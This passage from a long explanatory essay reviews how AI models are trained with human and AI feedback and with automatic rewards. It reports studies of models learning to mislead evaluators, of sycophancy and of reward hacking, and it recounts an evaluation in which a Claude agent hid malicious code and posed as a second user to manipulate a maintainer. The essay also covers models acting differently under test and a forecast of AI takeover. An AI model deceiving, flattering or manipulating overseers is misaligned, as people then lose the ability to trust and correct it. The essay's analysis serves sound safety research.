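At the peak in the illustration, two rounds instead of one would add 0.94 to the original 1.36. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it can hold only up to some number of rounds. More rounds also wouldn't reduce the losses from noise. The Google DeepMind team's results with online labels give the prediction some support. But updating doesn't guarantee an improvement, as Ye and Benton found with the grader they trained only on scores.

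### Wrong answers that convince people

The gold model is right by definition in all of these experiments, so they can't detect human errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation. To study those errors, researchers need tasks with known answers and real people to judge them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two such tasks. In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a solution to a competition-style problem. Wen and colleagues compared each model, which had about 7 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning.

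They used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the team watched their evaluators, who usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program. To imitate this, the team rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the problem's official set, which has 34 tests on average.

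The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the answers. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten, and both groups were paid more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
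|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first case, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not making less effort.

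Before reinforcement learning, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot, for example when it started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more persuasive evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which faulty programs passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but evaluators could see that it was wrong.

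Nobody had tried to train a deceptive model, and a method designed to detect deliberately planted flaws did hardly better than chance at detecting this unintended one.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models got better at the tasks, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. So the problem came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

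That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to fix the problem with better-informed raters. In the reading task, the correct answers came from people, three to five per question, who had no time limit. People could therefore answer the questions, but one person couldn't check them in three minutes. Wen and colleagues didn't test how much extra time would have helped, or whether AI assistance would have.

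### Sycophancy

People can also prefer a wrong answer because it agrees with them. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, often increases after RLHF. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) specify when this should happen.

Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects the user. As in the earlier formula for the ideal policy, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The share of answers that agree then changes by

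p × (1 − p) × (A − C) / Z

Here p is the share of answers that agreed at the start, A is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, C is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common whenever A is larger than C.

Suppose the model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, agreeing earns a reward of 1, correcting the user earns 0.5, and β is 0.5. Training raises agreement to 54%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same rewards would raise this to 2.7%. A model that reliably corrects the user before training is therefore fairly safe, and the danger is greatest on questions where it sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects.

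The exponential also gives extra weight to extreme scores. Agreement can therefore become more common even if corrections score higher on average, provided that a few agreeing answers score exceptionally well and the KL penalty is weak.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward for agreeing with the user depends on the average log-odds that raters choose an answer that agrees over one that corrects. A pair of answers in which raters choose agreement 60% of the time contributes 0.41, while a pair in which they choose it 5% of the time contributes −2.94. One pair of the second kind can therefore outweigh about seven of the first. Raters may lean towards agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

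In this analysis, sycophancy rises even though the reward model is assumed to fit an unlimited number of comparisons perfectly. This shows that collecting more of the same labels can't correct a bias the raters share.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. RLHF should therefore make a model more willing to correct people on most of these questions.

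The remedy they propose is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

penalty = β × log(A / C), if A is larger than C

In the invented case the penalty is 0.5, equal to agreement's advantage, and it brings agreement back to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing sycophancy, this one changes the trained policy least. They didn't test it, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model was used to choose among several answers.

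The penalty doesn't remove whatever sycophancy the model had at the start. It also requires the developer to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement automatically, which is hard when a model endorses something through tone or selective emphasis. The policy can also learn to exploit errors in the detector, as it can with any other grader.

In a well-known case from April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that post-training had given too much weight to short-term preferences. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in small trials had liked the new version, although some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

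Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias when people rate answers to their own questions, as users do when they click a thumbs-up. One incident in which several things changed at once can't confirm their conjecture. But ratings from more users would hardly have helped, since users' approval was part of the problem. OpenAI fixed it by listening to complaints and restoring the earlier version.

### Preferences that people don't remember

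Flattery and false confidence at least appeal to a real preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firm such preferences are by adapting an experiment that psychologists first ran with photographs of faces. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers, as RLHF labellers do, and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked.

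Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One had chosen a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer instead, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, this participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

The experiment suggests that many choices between chatbot answers rest on slight preferences, and that people may invent their reasons afterwards. It doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong, because labelling companies don't swap people's answers, and in real RLHF the original choices would have gone into the data. The result is a warning for anyone who trains graders on written explanations, although an expert who spends half an hour reviewing a research plan probably remembers their verdict.

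Wu then measured how unreliable labels affect a reward model by reversing some of the labels in Anthropic's public preference data. Reversing 10% of them lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a developer could easily overlook. Yet the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers halved once about 16% of the labels were reversed. For a larger model, with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved at about 33%. With half the labels reversed, so that they carried no information, picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than picking at random, but the score of the chosen answer still rose as the number of answers to choose from increased.

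Wrong labels on close calls did far more harm than the same number of wrong labels on easy pairs, and people are least sure of their judgement on close calls. Adding raters can average out random errors but not shared ones, and Wu argues that wording and layout push many raters in the same direction.

AI judges have a related weakness. When Wu correctly told thirteen AI models what they had chosen but pressed them to change their choices, the median model did so 91% of the time.

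### Learning to game the grader

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, alongside the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the two described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people. In Field's paraphrase, AI systems are learning to game this grading as they become more complex. Christiano told the audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

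One of Christiano's examples came from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete its task, but a human maintainer was blocking it. According to Field, the agent hid what it had done and created a second account, where it posed as an ordinary user to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. This is much more elaborate than a misleading argument about a reading passage, but both models got past a person by making bad work look acceptable. Christiano also warned that models under test already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

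The takeover warning is a personal forecast, and the experiments on small models can't confirm it. They do support the narrower claim that training exploits grading errors, whether the grader is a person or an automatic check. Wen and colleagues' programming model was rewarded by two automatic tests, with no human verdicts, and it learned to pass simple tests with programs that didn't work. A developer who replaces raters with automatic checks gets rid of flattery and haste, but the policy can still exploit anything the checks leave out.

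*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview that month in which Christiano said he expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

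## AI judges and written principles in place of human labels

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model does the labelling instead of humans, and the rest of the procedure is the same as in RLHF. This saves most of the human time that RLHF requires. If RLAIF works as well as RLHF, then RLHF's record is weaker evidence for the value of human labels than it first appears.

### Constitutional AI

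Eight months after publishing its helpful-and-harmless assistant, Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without any human labels about harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced those labels with 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. Under one principle, the model picks the less harmful answer, defined as the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

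The process starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so it readily answers harmful requests. The team gives it a harmful prompt and collects its answer. They then draw a principle at random and ask the model to use it to criticise and rewrite the answer. They do this four times for each prompt.

One prompt was the question about stealing from a grocery shop, which InstructGPT had answered with advice. Anthropic's model also gave advice at first, such as going when the shop is busy and taking small items. After one round of criticism, it called stealing wrong and suggested food banks. Later rounds changed little. The fourth criticism was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues found that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally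 less harmful. With large models, asking for a rewrite without any criticism worked almost as well.

The team then fine-tuned a fresh pre-trained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. This model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model read both answers and a randomly chosen principle, and gave a probability that each answer was better. The team trained a reward model on these probabilities and on human choices about helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning as usual.

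| Ingredient | From people | From AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 | 0 |
| Prompts designed to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons of harmlessness | 0 | 182,831 |
| Comparisons of helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 |

Constitutional AI removed the human labels for harmlessness but kept those for helpfulness. The model that criticised and rewrote the answers had also learned from human helpfulness labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues expected that developers could do without the helpfulness labels too, but they didn't test this.

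Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than the RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness. It also explained its objections, where the earlier assistant had often just said that it couldn't answer. But the crowdworkers who labelled the RLHF data had been asked simply for the less harmful answer, which rewarded evasion, whereas those in the new tests were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one. Part of the new assistant's advantage therefore probably came from the change in instructions.

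That is still an argument for written principles, because a developer who changes the goal can edit a sentence instead of collecting new labels. The team did this when overoptimisation against a reward model trained on AI feedback made the assistant preachy. After too much training, it told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

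### RLAIF against RLHF

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) isolated the effect of replacing human labels with AI ones, which Constitutional AI hadn't done. Using public datasets of paired answers, they trained one reward model on the original human choices and another on choices made by PaLM 2 Large, then one of Google's main language models. They used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model, and people judged the results.

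| Human evaluators' preference | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF over the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF in this table is statistically significant. On harmlessness, RLAIF did better. Evaluators rated 88% of its answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. Both reward models used the same Anthropic dataset, so the difference probably came from the labels. The AI judge matched the human harmlessness labels only about 72% of the time, and RLAIF's better result suggests that some of the judge's disagreements corrected errors in the human labels.

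The AI judge agreed with people on summaries 78% of the time, while people had agreed with one another 73–77% of the time. The comparison makes the AI judge look slightly better than it was, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been very confident. Agreement fell to 74% with a smaller judge and to 63% with the smallest. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

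They also had a model score answers from 1 to 10 during training, without a separate reward model. For helpful dialogue, the judge was an exact copy of the model at the start of training. People still preferred the trained model to the starting one 66% of the time, so a model can apparently recognise better answers than the ones it usually writes. None of the PaLM 2 judges had been through reinforcement learning, so they must have learned what a good answer looks like from pre-training text and example instructions, which people had largely written.

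These results are old, and they cover only short texts that an ordinary reader can judge. Developers have since used AI feedback much more widely. Lambert describes how they first used AI models to label preferences, then to evaluate finished models, and then to grade answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for tasks that have no single checkable answer.

### From labelling to writing rules

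Constitutional AI gives the written rules to the AI judge, while OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches them to the model that answers users. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains the idea, which comes from Guan and colleagues. Strong reasoning models give safer answers when the prompt includes a written safety policy, but including the whole policy every time makes prompts very long. Developers therefore train the model on examples of reasoning that identifies and applies the relevant rule, so that it learns to do this without the policy in the prompt.

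In OpenAI's version, the model learns from reasoned examples it produces itself. Other researchers use a stronger model to teach a weaker one. The 2026 paper compared several teacher models and found that the larger ones wrote fewer harmful answers. It attributes the unsafe behaviour that remains after training to the base model. This fits the earlier evidence that safety training makes bad answers rarer without removing the ability to produce them.

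Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that Anthropic has moved away from simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. In the constitution it published in January 2026, the company gives reasons for the behaviour it asks for. A spokesperson said that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways". Anthropic presents this as a belief rather than an experimental finding.

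The new document is much longer than the 16 principles of 2022. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts it at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published instructions that Claude Opus 4.5 receives before a conversation. The document still contains some firm rules, such as the ban on helping with biological weapons that Azar mentions. Azar also reports that Anthropic uses the document to produce synthetic training data.

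With both companies' methods, people spend less time labelling and more time writing rules and checking what models do with them. Fewer people now have much more influence over the result. A crowdworker's mistake affects one comparison, but in the 2022 project each principle guided about 11,400 of the 182,831 AI comparisons, so one badly worded sentence could have skewed thousands of labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues argued for written principles because anyone can read 16 sentences and object to them, while nobody can read 100,000 labels and work out what they add up to. They also admitted choosing their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a wider group of people should redraft them.

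"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also warns that if developers need less human labelling, they can more easily release a model that nobody has observed closely. People see a lot of what a model does when they label its outputs.

### Reward models from web text

Some researchers have tried to do without any judge. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on ordinary web pages about mathematics. They cut each passage in two and treated the real second half as the preferred answer to the first, and the second halves of other passages as rejected answers. A batch of 32 passages gives 992 comparisons at almost no cost, and the reward model learns from them with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

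The method worked much better when cuts could fall mid-sentence. The average gain on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick out the best answer, was 7.7 points, compared with 0.8 when cuts fell only between sentences. Fan and colleagues think this is because their way of cutting at sentence ends left unrelated passages in each batch, which made the wrong continuations too easy to spot. The gain was 16.1 points on the mathematics questions and 5.4 on the safety questions, even though the training text had nothing to do with safety.

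The finished reward models were still fairly weak. The best scored 57.0 on RewardBench 2, while a similarly sized reward model trained on millions of curated preferences scored 84.1.

Fan and colleagues also used their best reward model to train other models. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on competition mathematics problems, about as much as with reward models built from curated preferences. However, it reached 39.9% with a control reward model that was not trained on the web text, so most of the improvement on this test didn't come from training the reward model on that text. Both reward models were also built on an instruction-trained model, and that earlier training may have included human data.

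The experiment shows that ordinary text contains some information about what makes a good answer. Fan and colleagues say their method is meant to reduce the cost of human feedback, not replace it.

### How far to trust an AI judge

AI judges learn from human writing, so they can pick up human biases. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, both RLHF and RLAIF made answers longer, which suggests that the AI judge favored longer answers, as people do. Both methods still beat the starting model after a correction for length, so length doesn't fully explain the improvement.

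AI judges can also favour an answer because of the order in which the answers appear, particularly if the judge is a small model. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaging the results. Fan and colleagues list other documented problems, including inconsistent preferences, sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, and social and demographic biases.

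Style can badly mislead automatic graders. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a test that varies the style of right and wrong answers separately from their content. A leading 70-billion-parameter reward model picked the right answer 92.1% of the time when style favoured it, but only 54.0%, little better than chance, when style favoured the wrong one. The team's own 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 97.0% to 86.5%, so better training data can fix much of the problem. These graders were reward models rather than chatbots acting as judges, but AI models had labelled much of the public data that such reward models learn from.

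Shared blind spots are a more serious worry for safety. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 10% of prompts, and its judge misses 10% of all harmful answers. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the judge misses a harmful answer on only 1% of prompts. If the judge misses exactly the kinds of harm that the model commits, that figure rises to 10%, and the judge adds no protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* makes the same point about safety methods in general. If ten safeguards each fail a tenth of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but once in ten when their failures always coincide.

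RLAIF is open to this problem because the judge and the policy can come from the same starting model. Lee and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring, since training worked even when the two were identical at the start. But the study measured average preference, and a harm that both models overlook could be too rare, or too hard for a human evaluator to notice, to change the win rate much.

A judge might also favour its own style. This bias is hard to detect within RLAIF because both answers usually come from the same policy, so a general preference for that policy's writing would help neither. It matters more when a judge compares answers from different models, or a model's work with a person's. It could also build up during training, as the policy drifts towards whatever phrasing its judge scores highest. To limit the influence of any one model's preferences, Liu and colleagues combined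 the verdicts of several AI judges.

### Sending the right cases to people

Lee and colleagues tried combining human and AI labels in 2023 and found no improvement over human labels alone. More recent studies have had better results by choosing which cases people look at.

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected both human and AI labels for about 10,000 pairs of answers. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mix of the two, then used its predictions to pick the best mix. The chosen mix produced better reward models than either source alone, and the approach also worked on three other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity, which suggests that people are most useful on cases that are neither obvious nor extreme.

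*RLTHF* (2025) starts with AI labels for everything. A reward model trained on those labels then helps find the ones that are probably wrong, and people correct them. On Anthropic's preference data and OpenAI's summaries, the method matched the quality of full human labelling with less than half the human work.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a reward model trained on human preferences for routine cases and send the uncertain ones to a strong AI judge. The judge handles unfamiliar answers better than the reward model, but it is too expensive to use for every case.

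The Skywork project offers the clearest evidence that a little human labelling can support a much larger dataset. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million preference pairs from public sources. People carefully checked a small set, and AI judges assessed each new pair using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs. Automatic filtering then expanded the collection to 26 million without further human labelling.

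In a test of the first round, filtering new data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points compared with AI judges without them.

Human annotators also did better with help. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. When they also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt would need, they raised it by 1.1 points, and when search engines and AI assistants were added, they raised it by 3.2. The annotators still had to make the final decision. The most valuable human labels in this project were therefore made partly with AI help, and the AI judges did better when they had human examples to follow.

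Written reasons can also make human labels more useful. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train AI judges using the one or two sentences in which annotators explain a choice. During training, one copy of the judge is given the explanation, and a second copy learns to match the first copy's predictions without it. If the annotator wrote that an answer was "difficult to read", for example, the first copy gives readability more weight, and the second learns to do the same. On subjective questions, these judges were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate than judges trained only on whether their verdicts were right. The two kinds of judge did about equally well on objective questions.

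These studies support the reply that a limited amount of human data can keep AI labels in line with what people want. Random checks work well for measuring common errors but not rare ones. If people check 1,000 randomly chosen AI labels and find 10% wrong, the true error rate is probably within two percentage points of that, whether the full set contains a hundred thousand labels or a hundred million. But a fault that affects one label in 10,000 will probably not appear in the sample, and a hundred million labels would contain 10,000 cases of it. Targeted checking helps only if something flags the right cases, and a model used for flagging will miss errors that come from blind spots it shares with the judge.

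AI judges may also save only a limited amount of human data. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, cited by Fan and colleagues, concluded in 2024 that AI judges can't substitute for more data or stronger supervision beyond a constant factor, which their title gives as two. They studied the evaluation of frontier models, where the judge may be no better than the model it assesses.

### Were human labels ever essential?

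Human preference labels seem unnecessary for training models on short summaries and everyday conversation. Lee and colleagues replaced all of them with an AI model's choices, and their evaluators could not detect any loss in quality. This makes it easier to argue that safety training can keep up with scaling, because the supply of labels no longer depends on the number of human labellers. It also makes RLHF's success weaker evidence for the value of human labelling, since AI labels produced much the same improvement.

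But these projects all relied on human-written text, principles or examples, and usually on human evaluators to tell whether the training had worked. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a shift away from human judgement as the main way to evaluate each new answer, though the new signals may still depend on references, rules or environments that people created.

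The Skywork results in particular suggest that a small amount of human input helps more than people thought. AI labels added almost nothing there until people supplied carefully checked examples. If that holds more widely, developers can use far fewer human judgements, but each judgement, and any mistake in it, will have a larger effect.

AI feedback has done less to extend supervision beyond human skill. Researchers mostly trust AI judges because their choices agree with people's, or because people like the models trained on their feedback. Neither test can show whether an AI judge can identify the right answer when people can't.

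## Reaching beyond human skill with rewards that need no human judgement

A proof checker can accept or reject a proof that no mathematician could have found, including one too long for anybody to read. Many researchers therefore expect superhuman AI to come mainly from rewards like this, with human judges playing a much smaller part. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model that learns by pleasing human judges can't learn anything that those judges don't recognise as better.
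2. Models now produce too much work, and work that is too difficult, for people to judge.
3. Further progress must therefore come from rewards that don't pass through people.

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the best-known case for the first premise in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They call RLHF "incredibly effective" but think that relying on human judgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the model can't discover strategies that its raters underappreciate. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* starts from the second premise, that direct human supervision can't keep pace with the scale and complexity of what models generate.

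### How an automatic check trains a model

In RLVR, the policy writes several answers to the same problem and a program marks each one, usually with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A widely used algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

signal for an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

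Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. RLVR therefore needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves some of the time.

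How far these rewards can take a model beyond human skill depends on how its answers are checked. Comparing them with known answers works only for problems that somebody has already solved. A model trained this way might still learn general skills and apply them to unsolved problems, but the training would never have rewarded it for going further than people had. Training that uses a proof checker or the rules of a game can reward success on problems that nobody has solved.

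### Go, olympiad proofs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

AlphaGo Zero is the standard example. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how DeepMind's program began with random moves and the rules of Go, then played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. Its reward was the result of each game. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0.

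AlphaGo Lee had learned partly from human games, but it also had an older design, so that score doesn't isolate the effect of human data. Silver and colleagues made a closer comparison by training a network of the new design to imitate human players. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. Human games were clearly unnecessary for superhuman Go, since a larger AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11 after 40 days of training. Master had started from human games before improving through self-play.

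Go suits this method unusually well because playing games takes only computing power, the rules are exact, and every game has a winner. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems of this generation didn't move from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones.

They offer AlphaProof as evidence that the approach also works in mathematics, which is more open-ended than Go. This DeepMind system started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proof system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Spending one minute on each generated proof would take a person more than 800 years of full-time work.

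DeepSeek tried something similar with a language model. Its January 2025 paper on R1 describes R1-Zero, a preliminary model trained by applying RLVR directly to a base model, without demonstrations or preference labels. Simple rules rewarded a correct final answer and the required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also learned, without being shown how, to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps.

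R1-Zero's solutions were often hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek began R1's training with several thousand demonstrations. R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can learn to reason better without anyone ranking its answers. It is much weaker evidence that a model can surpass people, because people had already solved the problems and written most of the text that the base model learned from.

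### The mathematics of 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 did go beyond what people had managed. In May, OpenAI announced an answer to a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart (*An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, OpenAI, 2026). Mathematicians had long believed that a square grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of n. Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even with a δ this small, the number of pairs relative to the grid's grows without limit as n increases.

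In November an internal OpenAI model settled how the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows with n. The schoolbook method takes about n³. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how researchers had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, and many expected the true value to be 2. The model proved that it is exactly 9/4, and a version of the proof in the programming language Lean lets a computer check the exponent.

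Four days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had verified every step.

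These results would be the strongest evidence for the argument if they came from training without human judgement, but the developers' accounts don't show whether they did. OpenAI describes the model behind the May result as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. The company doesn't mention in its announcement what rewards the model learned from or how much human feedback it received. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) attributes an earlier result related to the Riemann hypothesis to "an unreleased research version of Claude". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, describes the model that found the matrix exponent only as an unnamed internal one.

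RLVR probably contributed a great deal, since large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning is now central to post-training. But nobody outside the companies can say how much automatic rewards, human preferences and the mathematics in the pre-training text each contributed. Lean checked the finished proofs, but that doesn't mean it supplied rewards during training.

People also helped find some of these results. By Alpöge's account, the search began with an easier kind of problem, and Alpöge then steered it towards an area where two ideas might be combined. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. For some of its entries to First Proof, a challenge of mathematical problems, OpenAI submitted the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". The human share was small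 on other problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at its usual prices. People then wrote them up with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean.

### What people can still recognise

Raters can only reward what they recognise as better, but people can often recognise work that they couldn't have produced, so this limit is less strict than it sounds. Nobody had found OpenAI's arrangement of points in nearly 80 years, but outside mathematicians could check the proof and write a companion paper explaining it. If they had been raters in an RLHF project, they would have rewarded the proof.

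Even weak judgement can be enough when many people contribute. Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of 101 raters will then be right about 98% of the time, and a reward model can learn from their choices a difference that no single rater sees reliably. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. So this approach reaches its limit when people start to lean towards the wrong answer. The readers who accepted most of a trained model's wrong arguments about a passage had already reached that point, even though people with more time could do the task.

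Silver and Sutton illustrate this worry with history. An agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People got past each of these views by testing their ideas against the world, which an AI system that learns only from people's opinions cannot do.

I think this is right about opinions, but it doesn't rule out people as a source of reward.

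Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on what they call prejudgement, such as an expert's rating of a cake recipe before anyone has baked it. They call a reward grounded if it depends on what happened, as when someone eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty. Both rewards come from a person. Silver and Sutton also suggest letting users steer the rewards. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a score, and the system would adjust the formula over time based on the user's satisfaction. In this way, they write, "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning".

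The claim that people can't judge what models now produce is truer of the amount of output than of its difficulty. No one can read 17 million lines of Lean. Faisal reports that OpenAI's own staff overlooked a second result in the matrix paper. While working out the exponent, the model had proved a new lower bound on the computation needed to check whether all the items in a list are different, a kind of result that researchers had sought since the 1970s. Two outside mathematicians noticed it after publication. A proof checker couldn't have noticed it, because it tests whether a proof is valid, not whether the result is important.

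Given a few weeks and enough interest, experts have understood some very difficult proofs. OpenAI released its proof that a matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4 is achievable on 2 October. By the end of the month, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka had published an explanation with an explicit algorithm (Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*), and Maier lists several other researchers who have proved or extended the result in their own ways. Experts have also unpacked a proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, though Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that being unpacked sets this proof apart from other recent AI proofs.

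A training signal that takes weeks of expert attention per answer is useless. But the number of answers alone was never a reason to give up on human judgement, since RLHF has always used a reward model to score the answers that people don't read. The two premises also allow other options, such as AI judges or people working with AI help. They support a weaker conclusion, that where an exact check exists, it can train a model to a higher level of skill than human raters can.

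### Where the human knowledge comes in

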